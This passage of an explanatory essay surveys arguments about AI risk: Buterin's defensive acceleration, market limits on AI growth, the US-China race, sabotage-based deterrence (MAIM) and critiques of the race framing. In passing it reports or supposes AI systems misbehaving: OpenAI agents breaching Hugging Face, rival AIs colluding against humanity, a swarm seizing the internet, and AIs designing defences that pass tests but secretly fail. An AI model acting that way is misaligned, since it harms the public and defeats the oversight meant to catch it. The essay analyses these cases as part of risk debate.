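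Buterin's plan therefore requires some success in aligning at least the defenders' AIs. That may be easier than aligning the most powerful system, since an adviser could be an older model that people understand better. But a weaker model might miss a stronger one's manipulation, and no one knows how large a gap in ability it could handle.

### Defensive acceleration

Buterin had set out the thinking behind these proposals in *My techno-optimism* (2023), a month after Marc Andreessen published a manifesto for faster technological progress. Buterin shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm but argued that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed. Some technologies reduce the harm done by others, and he argued that companies that maximise profit won't automatically develop enough of these protective technologies. He proposed deliberately speeding up their development, a policy he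 calls defensive acceleration, or d/acc.

In his reply to *AI 2027*, Buterin sums this up as "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves". Hunting wolves would mean having a single dominant power watch everyone for threats, and a misaligned AI could seize that power's systems and use them to attack. Buterin's policy resembles the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, although he is willing to assume far more powerful AI.

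Defensive acceleration is compatible with delaying the strongest AI. Buterin thinks superintelligence would be less dangerous if it arrived in ten years rather than three, and less dangerous still in thirty. He favours alignment research, transparency rules for laboratories and perhaps a treaty on the most advanced chips. Some of the technology that makes hardware secure would also help inspectors check that countries were obeying the treaty.

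By November 2026, Vitalik Buterin apparently considered slowing AI hopeless and feared a form of safety that amounts to dominance by a few, as Dobler (2026) reports in *Vitalik Buterin warnt*. He can still believe that a slowdown would be good, but without one, the defences he advocates have to be ready sooner.

He disagrees with many safety researchers about access. If defence fails mainly when one actor gets far ahead, spreading AI more widely helps protect everyone else. This argument doesn't require optimism about the outcome. Emad Mostaque, who co-founded the image-generation company Stability AI, told Shapira in *Emad Mostaque Has A 50% P(Doom) & A Plan To Lower It* that he wanted to give everyone "universal AI" to improve the odds.

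Sharing powerful AI makes it harder for one system to dominate, but Smith's scenario shows how it could also help one person cause a disaster. If one person in ten million would try to release a plague, a model with a billion users would have a hundred such users. It would be much safer to share the most dangerous biological abilities after the filters and sensors were in place, but Buterin doesn't say in what order these things should happen.

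### AIs that have to pay their way

Prakash Narayanan, a former investment banker (not the computer scientist discussed earlier), expects faster progress than most doom forecasters do. In a November 2026 debate with Shapira, he predicted recursive self-improvement within a year. He put the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero", but gave a 5% chance that silicon would replace every human body by then.

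His reason is that AI is a "multiplayer game". However clever an AI becomes, it needs more data centres to keep growing. These take time to build, someone has to pay for them, and other companies and AIs compete for the same resources. He compares stories of unlimited growth to perpetual motion machines, as Yampolskiy does with permanent control of AI.

Recent prices support the claim that growth is expensive. *Is Compute the New Oil?* (Westenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business raised the hourly price of an H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022, by 15% between August and October, from $5.19 to $5.97. Yet the four biggest cloud and internet companies plan to spend over $700 billion this year, so investors are willing to pay. Because the market rewards AI that looks useful to buyers, a misaligned AI that earned money and seemed helpful could attract investment as easily as a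 safe one. The market therefore protects humanity only if buyers can detect the danger.

Buterin also wants AIs to have financial reasons to behave. According to Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026), he wants AI agents to pay one another, post security deposits and settle disputes through Ethereum. An agent that cheated could lose its deposit, which should deter cheating when the agent would gain less than it stands to lose. It wouldn't deter a takeover, because an AI that won could stop anyone from collecting the penalty.

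Markets need someone to enforce contracts and property rights, so the economic argument relies on the same physical and digital defences as Buterin's. Even with those defences, trade among AIs might leave people poor if the AIs could outbid them for land and energy. Shapira goes further in *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity* (2026), claiming that "the equilibrium is lethal" even if the superintelligences are aligned.

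Prakash Narayanan puts the probability of AI doom at exactly zero. Under the rules of probability, no evidence can raise an estimate of zero, so his forecast fails the test of whether anything could count against it. An estimate of 0.1% would be nearly as optimistic and could still change with new evidence.

### How far behind can a rival be?

Smith agrees that AI could become godlike, but he expects "multiple gods" and no single ruler. The writer Richard Hanania also argued that superhuman AIs would check one another, in a debate published as *Richard Hanania vs. Liron Shapira*. So far, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), only five companies have been able to spend the billions needed for a cutting-edge model, and three of them are getting poor results. The other two, OpenAI and Anthropic, lead the field. Freely downloadable models are some months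 behind.

If progress is fast enough, a rival that trails by a few months could be years behind in ability. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent trails OpenBrain by two months when OpenBrain's research is running at 10 to 50 times the human rate, so the lag equals 20 to 100 months of ordinary progress.

In *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, gives reasons why the step from human-level AI to superintelligence could be short or long. Recursive self-improvement could shorten it, while shortages of computing power or a lack of training data for superhuman abilities could lengthen it. Buterin's case is much stronger if the step is long, because rivals and defenders then have time to catch up.

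The economist Robin Hanson has questioned how one AI would get so far ahead. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his argument that an AI's superintelligence can't explain why its owners missed its early growth, because it wasn't yet superintelligent. The reply is that developers often don't know what a model can do until some time after training it. OpenAI's delay in recognising its own agents' attack on Hugging Face is a small example. Hanson's objection is still useful because it draws attention to the period when people could notice a dangerous lead and stop it from growing.

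### Failures that give a second chance

Smith worries slightly less when an AI agent disobeys, because a disobedient agent is a less reliable weapon for someone like his teenager, and everyone else can learn of the danger from its mistakes. He thinks governments rarely act on a danger until they have seen a small version of it. American officials began to watch fertiliser sales closely only after a bomber used fertiliser to kill well over a hundred people in Oklahoma City in 1995. Nuclear powers built about 70,000 warheads before they made deep cuts.

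This pattern fits cybersecurity fairly well. Attacks are frequent, most victims can rebuild their systems, and defenders learn from each break-in. Defenders would have far fewer chances to learn from biological attacks, since the first successful engineered plague could kill a large part of the population. LeCun's expectation that countermeasures will follow AI, as they followed earlier technologies, has the same limit, because filters and sensors have to be in place before the first disaster.

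### When the rivals cooperate

Having many AIs protects people only if the AIs don't act together. *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined* observes that most stories in which many AIs take over seem to assume a central body that directs them. Without one, each AI would have to trust the others to follow a plan and keep it from humans. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the difficulty of coordinating exposes the isolated copies of Agent-4.

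But rival AIs can make deals without a leader directing them. In the race ending, the American and Chinese AIs make a deal at humanity's expense. Similarly, at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European states that distrusted one another agreed on rules for dividing Africa. No African state took part, and the balance of power among the European states did not protect Africans.

If the leading AIs had such a deal, they could also undermine Buterin's defences, since people would rely on AIs to design most of them. For example, they could design a filter that works in every test but fails against one particular pathogen. To prevent this, people would need a capable AI outside the coalition, or would need to understand the designs well enough to check them themselves.

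The breach of Hugging Face shows that AI agents can cooperate in ways their makers didn't intend. Those agents all belonged to OpenAI, however, so this is weak evidence about AIs from competing companies. How well rival systems guard against one another depends largely on how different they are. If five guardian AIs each had an independent 20% chance of being misaligned, the chance that all five were would be about 0.03%. If they shared a training method with one hidden flaw, that chance could be as high as 20%. This supports Buterin's preference for local and open-source systems, but only if those systems aren't near-copies of the same few models.

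### What rivalry between states does to the balance

China's AI programme makes it harder for an American company to dominate the world, and vice versa. Buterin therefore objects to the idea that America must race ahead of China. A leader with no rivals would have no one to stop it if its AI turned out to be misaligned, so by this reasoning two competing states are safer than one dominant state.

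Competition also gives each state reasons to weaken the defences that Buterin wants. He expects developers to find bugs before attackers do because both will have the same tools. But an intelligence agency would rather keep the best bug-finding tool secret and save the bugs it finds to use against rivals. Buterin regards actors close to the military as the main source of risk, and warns that they will try to exempt themselves from any treaty on advanced chips. A treaty with that exemption could let the most dangerous AI programmes advance while civilian defenders slowed down.

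A state that fears a foreign rival may also reduce the number of competing AI companies at home, as the President does in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* by merging the American companies. The merger helps the United States keep up with China, but it removes independent laboratories that might have noticed a misaligned system or built defences against it. The two countries could remain evenly matched with only one AI each, and if both AIs were misaligned, nobody would have a trustworthy one.

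## State rivalry as the main danger

Buterin relies on competition between the United States and China to stop either country's AI from taking over. The investor Marc Andreessen wants America to win that competition outright. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he argued that AI will never decide to kill anyone and that the greatest danger is Chinese dominance of the technology. Others share his fear of a rival's victory but think AI could decide to kill people. Some of them worry that a state about to lose the race would start a war to prevent its rival from winning.

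### Why Andreessen dismisses a takeover

Andreessen calls the fear of a takeover a category error because it treats AI as a living thing. Billions of years of evolution made animals fight to survive, but AI, in his view, is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. It isn't alive, so it has no goals, and he thinks it is no more likely to come to life than a toaster.

This argument works against the film version, in which a computer comes alive and turns on its makers. It is much weaker against *AI 2027*, because a program can pursue a goal without being alive. A chess program has no wish to win, yet it steers towards checkmate whatever its opponent does. Agent-4 gets its goals from training, not from evolution. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face weren't alive either. In notes on the essay, the writer Alan Jacobs also disputes Andreessen's claim that people control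 AI. Language models have invented court rulings when users asked about legal cases, although nobody designed them to.

Andreessen agrees that AI will help bad people do bad things. His remedy resembles Buterin's. He would enforce the laws that already forbid most such acts, and use AI to strengthen defences against hacking and disease. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he thinks the methods for building AI are too widely known for restrictions to work. He argues that a ban would require a world government that monitored every computer.

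He treats China as a separate and more frightening risk. He says the Communist Party sees AI as a way to control its population and intends to export that system through 5G networks, development loans and apps such as TikTok. He proposes the strategy Ronald Reagan used against the Soviet Union, "We win, they lose." Under this strategy, he argues, companies should build AI as fast as they can, open-source developers should face no regulatory barriers, and the government should help make American and Western AI dominant worldwide, eventually even in China.

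If he is right about the Party's aims, the harm he describes is quite plausible. A country that runs its public services on Chinese AI might import censorship and surveillance with it, even if that AI isn't superintelligent. But he also argues that nobody can hoard AI, because companies earn most by selling new technologies to everyone. If so, China will have AI too, and free American models will help it catch up. America could still win more of the world's users, but a cheaper rival could take them away.

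Andreessen complains that doom forecasters never explain how we would know we were entering a danger zone, but he doesn't explain how we would know that China was about to dominate AI.

### Winning as American policy

Andreessen noticed that once China came up, conversations about AI in Washington changed completely and people started to talk about helping American companies beat the Chinese (Fortune, 2023).

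The Trump administration has since made this its official position. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." That May, Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* asked him whether the government could pause AI if it became dangerous. Vance, who had read *AI 2027* and might have to make that decision, said he didn't know. If America paused and China didn't, he said, Americans might end up enslaved to AI under Chinese control. His answer matches the fourth link of *AI 2027*.

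The administration published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. According to the plan, the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It therefore calls for fewer regulations, faster permits for data centres, and exports of American chips and models as a package. As written, the plan also addresses safety, recommending research into how to control AI systems and tests of the strongest models for national security risks.

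In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Trump went further that September, describing calls to slow AI down as a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake America (The Korea Times, 2026, *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*). His reason was that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*).

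In practice, the policy has been less single-minded. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Trump restricts exports of the most advanced chips but has been open to selling China Nvidia's H200. He has also held off on sanctioning Chinese companies that copy American models through distillation, which means training one model on a better model's answers. China could respond by restricting rare earths, which American missiles and drones need, and American data centres depend on Chinese components. These compromises suggest that Trump doesn't think AI will settle everything, or that he knows America can't keep its AI lead without Chinese supplies.

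### How a small lead could become decisive

Trump's slogan doesn't explain why the winner in AI would win everything else. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an explanation in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, a leading example of the dominance doctrine.

He argues that recursive self-improvement would speed up the leader's progress before anyone else's. With a lead of a few months, the leader could then have a far superhuman AI while its rivals had one of roughly human ability. The leader would use its AI to invent weapons and run the factories that make them. Amadori and colleagues quote his examples, which include superhuman hacking, billions of drones, and enough interceptors to send thousands against each incoming missile.

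The interceptors matter most, because nuclear weapons normally protect a weaker state from a stronger one. If the leader could shoot down every missile, it could order its rivals to end their AI projects without fearing nuclear retaliation.

That would be an extraordinarily demanding thing to achieve. Suppose a rival can launch 100 warheads and the leader's defences stop each of them with an independent probability of 99%. The chance that at least one gets through is

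1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The leading state would need a far better missile defense system, and would have to trust it without having tried it in a real war. A superintelligence might build one, but the factories would take time, and the rival could see them under construction. The rival could then add warheads or find ways to deliver them without missiles.

Aschenbrenner and Andreessen both want America to win, but they disagree about how dangerous AI itself is. Aschenbrenner thinks the period of rapid self-improvement will be precarious. In his view, a tight race would force both sides to abandon caution, while a long lead would let America slow down at the most dangerous moment. He hopes that once China saw it couldn't win, it would agree to give up building its own superintelligence in return for a share of the benefits and a promise that America wouldn't interfere in its affairs.

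### Deterrence by sabotage

Would a state that was about to lose really accept a deal? *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang assumes that it would be more likely to attack the winner's data centres. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Wang was hardly against winning, since he had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement weeks earlier to tell Trump that America had to win the AI war, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. But all three think an open bid for an AI monopoly would be reckless. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

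1. A rival's superintelligence is a threat whether or not the rival can control it. If it can, it may overpower everyone else, as the conquistadors did the Aztecs. If it can't, the AI endangers all countries.
2. Other states therefore have a strong reason to stop any project that gets close.
3. They also have the means. An advanced AI project needs huge data centres, which are hard to hide and easy to damage. A rival could begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to cyberattacks against the computers or their power supply, and finally launch missiles.
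4. A government that expects this has little to gain from a sudden dash for superintelligence, because it would probably lose the project before finishing it.
5. Each side therefore holds back, and the pause gives them time to negotiate rules and inspections.

They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think the major powers are already in this position, because sabotage is much easier than building a superintelligence. They want governments to make it more stable by agreeing in advance which acts would provoke which responses, and by putting data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

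This is a real answer to the fourth link of *AI 2027*. Each state only has to expect its own project to fail if it goes too far. Neither has to trust the other or care about safety.

The nuclear comparison is misleading in one respect, though. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas a state practising MAIM has to act before its rival succeeds, based on its judgement of what is happening inside the rival's computers.

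### Would the threat work?

Detection is probably the weakest point. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that spies could easily misjudge how close a rival is to superintelligence. Satellites can find a data centre, but they can't tell whether the AI inside is serving customers or training its successor. A better algorithm may leave no trace outside the laboratory. Spies would have to get inside, and even insiders may be slow to understand what they see, as OpenAI was after the attack on Hugging Face.

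If a state misses the warning signs, its rival gets superintelligence, but if it sees danger where there is none, it may bomb a data centre that was only running chatbots. Fast progress makes both mistakes more likely because officials have less time to check.

Even a correct warning could start a war. The state that suffers the first cyberattack may respond in kind, and neither side can be sure the other will stop there. It may also move its work underground or spread it over many sites, which would make the next cyberattack harder and missiles more tempting. Agreed limits would help, but hostile governments would have to negotiate them, and a private understanding that covert sabotage is tolerable could break down the first time sabotage killed someone.

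Then there is the question of whether anyone would believe the threat. Suppose a government values success at G, would lose C if rivals wrecked its project, and thinks they would do so in time with probability p. It has nothing to gain from a dash when

p > G / (G + C)

Sabotage has to be more reliable to deter a state that has more to gain. If success is worth nine times what the state would lose by failing, its rivals' sabotage has to work more than 90% of the time. If success is worth 99 times the loss, the sabotage has to work more than 99% of the time.

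The rival will attack another nuclear power only if it expects to lose more by waiting than it would lose in the retaliation. A modest AI advantage wouldn't justify an attack, so the threat is believable only when the advantage at stake is enormous, which is also when the other side has the most reason to cheat.

Fear of losing control makes deterrence easier. A leader who thinks his own superintelligence might escape will value it less, so weaker threats will deter him. A leader who thinks AI will simply obey will be much harder to deter. MAIM therefore depends on governments believing at least part of the doom scenario. Trump's statements in September don't suggest that he believes any of it.

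Defenders of the scheme can fairly reply that nuclear deterrence has also had false alarms and vague red lines, and that the scheme only has to make a dash look unwise. A cautious government might hold back at a 50% risk of sabotage if failure would also mean a wider war. But the scheme would then depend on the kind of luck the world needed during the Cold War, with much less time to correct a mistake.

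### Can an ordinary tool decide the world order?

If AI is a tool like any other, as Andreessen holds, a country that trails by six months gets the same tool six months later, and it is unclear why that delay should decide who runs the world. Aschenbrenner's position avoids this difficulty.

The best reply is that ordinary tools, which have no goals of their own and stay under human control, have decided wars before. At Omdurman in 1898, an army under British command with machine guns and modern artillery killed about 10,000 Sudanese and lost fewer than 50 men. A Chinese cybersecurity analyst made a similar comparison about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. He wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had a Gatling gun. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on the rivalry between the United States and China,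 quotes the remark.

So Andreessen isn't contradicting himself when he calls AI controllable and also fears a Chinese lead. But the lead at Omdurman was large, and the Sudanese had no industry that could have produced such weapons in time. Sixteen years later, both sides in the First World War had machine guns, and the result on the Western Front was a stalemate. The conquistadors also had better weapons than the Aztecs, but they had thousands of local allies too, and smallpox killed a large part of the population.

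Even a monopoly on a powerful technology may not be enough for a state to control its rivals, because the advantage has to be large enough to use and the state's leaders have to be willing to use it. For four years after 1945, only the United States had nuclear weapons. In that time the Soviet Union brought Eastern Europe under communist rule, blockaded West Berlin and built its own bomb. The United States had few bombs at first, and its leaders didn't want to start another world war.

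A small lead in AI could matter more than these examples suggest if it kept growing, which is why Aschenbrenner's argument depends on recursive self-improvement. But AI that redesigns itself faster than people can follow is no longer an ordinary tool, and it is also the AI that doom forecasters expect people to lose control of. Andreessen would need a further argument to claim both that AI is an ordinary tool and that a small lead in it would decide the world order.

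### A lead in what?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, fears both a loss of control over AI and a Chinese lead in developing it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked companies to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the breach of Hugging Face had shown how a swarm of agents could get out of hand. He warned that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. But he also wrote that a Chinese lead would put the world in grave danger. Chinese projects would run the risks of misalignment that American companies were trying to prevent, and if they avoided those, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

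Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, published a reply the next day, *The Race to What?* (2026). He agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei skips most of the steps between a better model and a conquered democracy. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots in its factories, better cyber defences or more engineers. Drones need minerals, factories, supply lines and trained units, none of which come from a high benchmark score. Bauschard wants to know which ability a country leads in, by how much, whether it works outside the laboratory, and whether the other side can counter it before the next release erases the lead.

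Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that advanced AI may escape human control and then imagining it as an obedient weapon of the Chinese state. This seems unfair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese AI might be misaligned and would be dangerous even if it weren't. A better complaint is that Amodei is more hopeful about American companies, although Anthropic's own models had breached three organisations during tests.

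Amodei and Anthropic have answered some of Bauschard's questions elsewhere. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei named four ways an autocracy could use AI against its own people: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and an AI strategist he called a "virtual Bismarck", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. *2028* divides the rivalry into four contests: over the best models, their use at home, their sale abroad and political stability during the transition. Anthropic considers models the most important but admits that China could make up for a weaker model by adopting it faster. It also rejects the idea that the race has a finish line.

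The company claims that new military abilities could reach the battlefield in weeks. This is believable for hacking, since a program that finds flaws in software doesn't have to be manufactured. With Mythos Preview's help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If China had got such a model first, it could have used the same bugs to break into American systems. The claim is much weaker for drones. A better model might coordinate a swarm within weeks, but only if someone had already built the drones. An AI lead therefore turns into power faster in cyberspace than in areas where a country has to manufacture something.

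Even then, the lead may not last if developers use similar tools to fix the bugs, as Buterin expects. A lead of a few months could cause a great deal of damage without changing who governs the world.

America's very large lead in computing power has so far produced a fairly small lead in models. Bauschard cites estimates that America has more than ten times as many data centres as China. *2028* reports that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Yet Anthropic estimates that American models are ahead by "several months" or more. It blames the small gap on smuggled chips, foreign data centres and distillation. Anthropic sells the models that Chinese companies copy, so it would profit from the stricter controls it recommends.

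### Spending the lead on safety

Amodei wants to use America's lead to buy time. He accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, and a little algebra shows why. Suppose American companies lead by L months and cut their speed to a fraction r of what it was, while China keeps going. The gap shrinks by 1 − r months every month, so it lasts L/(1 − r) months. During that period the Americans make progress that would normally take them rL/(1 − r) months. The extra time is the difference:

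L/(1 − r) − rL/(1 − r) = L

A leader with a six-month lead can work at half speed for a year, doing six months' work, before its rivals catch up. If it slows down more, they catch up sooner, and it still gains six months of extra time in total.

Amodei thinks that an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. A lead of several months over China is too short to allow that. Anthropic believes that tighter controls could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would be long enough, but only if America used all of it and let China catch up. Yet NDTV quotes Amodei as wanting a lead "as large as possible", and each month used for caution would shorten that lead.

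The calculation may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that China's progress doesn't depend on America's. If Chinese companies keep up partly by copying, as Anthropic says, they would also slow down when there was less to copy, and America's lead would last longer. That would help Amodei's plan and weaken his warning about how quickly China could pull ahead.

Otherwise Amodei needs China to slow down too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still proposes safety talks with Beijing while "holding the line on export controls". China's government has shown little enthusiasm for this. According to The Korea Times, its foreign ministry called the first essay fearmongering, and the state-run *Global Times* described it as a Cold War playbook. An agreement that kept China permanently behind would offer its leaders very little unless they too feared losing control of AI.

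Much like Aschenbrenner, Anthropic expects talks to go best when America is far ahead. Bauschard points to a danger in such a lead. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy*, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or attack American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to human-level AI. A large lead could then make Beijing think it had little time left to act.

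The disagreement may depend on whether China expects to catch up later. If it does, it can wait and negotiate, but if it believes, as Aschenbrenner does, that the gap will soon become permanent, waiting is its worst option. American officials who want to avoid a war therefore have a reason to stop telling China that whoever wins AI wins everything. In September 2026 the two governments set up a hotline for AI incidents, which could at least help them tell an accident from an attack.

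## The case that the AI race is misdescribed

Aschenbrenner, Andreessen and the White House describe AI as a race that either the United States or China will win. Another group of critics accepts that the two countries compete and that falling behind is a disadvantage, but denies that there is a finish line or that a short lead would decide much. If they are right, the fourth link of *AI 2027* is weaker than it looks, because a government that expects to lose little by pausing has less reason to refuse.

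### Machine tools and dyes

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose work Narayanan and Kapoor drew on, gives this view a historical basis in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding thinks that with general-purpose technologies, which many industries can use and which keep improving, the advantage goes to the country that spreads the technology most widely through its economy. He rejects, for these technologies, the common theory that a country pulls ahead by inventing the key products of new industries and collecting the profits before others catch up. Spreading a technology takes decades and depends on what he calls skill infrastructure: the colleges, standards and professional bodies that produce large numbers of competent engineers.

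One of his cases is the rivalry between Germany and the United States before the First World War. The United States became the more productive economy, even though Germany seemed better placed to win. German companies made most of the world's synthetic dyes, and German universities were so far ahead in chemistry and physics that ambitious Americans went there to study.

Ding credits machine tools, such as the lathes and milling machines that cut metal into precise shapes. American gunmakers used them to make interchangeable parts. The makers of sewing machines, bicycles and later cars also needed to cut metal accurately, so mechanics could take techniques from one industry to the next. New colleges trained large numbers of mechanical engineers, and standard screw threads let one company's parts fit another's machines. In Ding's account, Germany had better scientists but was worse at getting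 new machinery into ordinary workshops.

The theory implies that a country whose hospitals and factories learn to use AI well will gain more than one that has the best model for six months. Ding has also argued that China is much weaker at spreading technologies than at inventing them, so counts of papers and patents make it look stronger than it is.

America also had a huge home market, cheap raw materials and millions of immigrants, and a few historical cases can't separate these causes. The theory explains economic power over decades, not the effect of inventing a decisive weapon. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points out that the Second World War would have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the first atomic bomb. It is less clear that coming second mattered so much during the Cold War. Ding's theory is therefore a good guide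 if AI resembles machine tools, but not if it resembles the bomb in 1945. It would also need revising if AI could do the work of the ordinary engineers it emphasizes and adapt itself to each workplace.

### No equivalent of the Moon landing

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) make a factual argument and a policy argument. The factual argument is that "race" describes the competition badly.

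The space race ended when Americans walked on the Moon. Military AI has no such endpoint, because each side keeps adding abilities and the other soon acquires them. A leader could make its advantage permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's research and monitoring it indefinitely, or threatening it into submission. Arbel and Tokson think officials who intend any of these should admit it. Gwern's *'Winning' AI Arms Races* similarly asks people who want to race what America would do if it reached human-level AI a year or two before China, while China was catching up.

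Knowledge about AI also leaks, so a leader who speeds up may help its rivals speed up too. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasons at length before answering, and revealed little about how it worked. Competitors still learned from the release that the approach worked, so they knew where to put their effort. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, four months later. Companies can also learn from a rival through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Anthropic says three Chinese companies did this to its models, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with them.

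Arbel and Tokson admit that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process for printing the most advanced chips. Both depend on factories, enormous investment and unwritten know-how, whereas AI methods spread through papers, public access to models and researchers who change jobs. This concession may matter more than they allow, because the best AI runs on chips made with that lithography. Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*, cites an estimate that Chinese companies own only 5% of the world's AI computing power. Even a company that can copy an idea in four months can't copy a data centre the same way. If progress comes to depend on running huge numbers of AI researchers, as it does in *AI 2027*, the American lead could last longer than R1 suggests.

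Arbel and Tokson see little reason to expect a permanent winner in business either. People switch between models to save money or time, and a model, unlike a social network, doesn't become much more useful to one customer because others use it.

Recursive self-improvement is the hardest case for them. They argue that it would give the leader a lasting advantage only if progress became exponential, and they expect diminishing returns instead. Suppose the follower always matches the leader's progress six months late. If ability doubles every month, the leader stays 64 times ahead, but if it rises by the same amount each month, the leader has twice the follower's ability after a year and only 11% more after five years. METR's measure of task length has grown exponentially, but companies have also spent far more each year, so the trend doesn't show what would happen if self-improvement ran into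 a shortage of chips or electricity.

### How companies used the China argument

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, calls the race "the most dangerous fiction" in a 2025 paper of that name. The title is stronger than his argument, because he accepts that the two countries compete. In his view, the fiction is that they are already racing for a decisive and permanent advantage. Such an advantage would require that AI speed up AI research and that the leader be able to hold its lead indefinitely. In a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues, he grants that AI could plausibly reach that point. He fears that American policy, though presented as a response to such a race, will start one.

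In April 2026 he and three co-authors followed this with *When the chips are down*, a study of how technology companies used the rivalry with China. One co-author's summary for Transformer starts in 2017, when the Chinese government announced that it wanted the country to lead the world in AI by 2030. The following year, when Mark Zuckerberg appeared before the Senate over Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal, he warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would leave the United States behind its Chinese competitors.

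Defence companies used the same argument to ask for money. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Scale won a $249 million contract in 2022. The Biden administration used fear of China to justify restrictions on chip exports, and the Trump administration has used it to justify deregulation. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

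In 2026, companies invoked China on both sides of a dispute over open-weight models, which anyone can download. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." According to the Internet Governance Project (2026), executives at Anthropic and OpenAI warned officials privately that Chinese companies were copying their models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then published an open letter arguing that America needed open models to stay in the lead, and more than 100 companies signed it.

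This is good evidence that the argument is politically useful, and that officials would hear it constantly even if it were weak. But a company can profit from a true warning, so this isn't evidence that the argument is false. Commercial interest also doesn't explain all of the support, because some of the people who spread the race story were trying to prevent a disaster. Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, was worried about global catastrophe and also funded two research institutes that seem to have shaped Biden's policy.

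### What would deregulation buy?

Gilad Abiri teaches law at Peking University. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, examines the belief that a country should drop its safety rules to win the race and restore them afterwards. He calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it makes sense only if three things are true:

1. The extra speed produces a lead that lasts.
2. Safety rules slow companies down enough to affect the race.
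3. The country that gets there first is safer overall, despite its weaker safeguards.

He cites Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, as evidence against a lasting lead. The best American model led the best Chinese one there by 9.3% in January 2024 and by 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 over the course of 2024. American AI companies attracted $109 billion in private investment that year and Chinese ones $9.3 billion, so more money doesn't guarantee a lasting lead. But the rankings and test scores may exaggerate how close the two sides are, because gaps on a test have to shrink as both sides approach full marks, and public rankings leave out models that companies haven't released.

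Abiri's evidence on whether rules slow companies down comes mostly from other industries. The typical review time for a new drug in the United States fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. A British scheme that lets financial companies test products under supervision cut the time to authorisation by 40%. These examples show that regulation can be made faster, but not how it compares with no regulation.

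Abiri's example from AI suggests the opposite. Baidu had to delay its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while Chinese regulators assessed it. Abiri mentions this to show that China has strict rules of its own, but six months is about as long as the leads that people are fighting over. His argument about leads partly answers this objection, because if they soon disappear, a six-month handicap should too. Chinese regulators also became faster, and he reports that they later approved most leading models within weeks.

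On security, he argues that weaker rules help attackers. A model that helps design a pathogen, for example, is more dangerous without checks on who orders synthetic DNA. If both countries drop their rules, they both take on the extra risk without gaining on each other.

In a simple game, two countries each choose whether to keep or drop their rules. Let v be the value of getting ahead by being the only country to drop its rules, c the harm that dropping them does at home, and s the harm it does to the other country. The table shows the result for the home country.

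| | Rival keeps its rules | Rival drops its rules |
|---|---|---|
| Home keeps its rules | 0 | −v − s |
| Home drops its rules | v − c | −c − s |

Dropping the rules changes the home country's result by v − c, whatever the rival does. If v is larger than c, both countries drop their rules, and both end up worse off than if neither had. Abiri argues for a smaller v and a larger c. If c is larger than v, each country is better off keeping its rules even when the other doesn't, so there is no dilemma.

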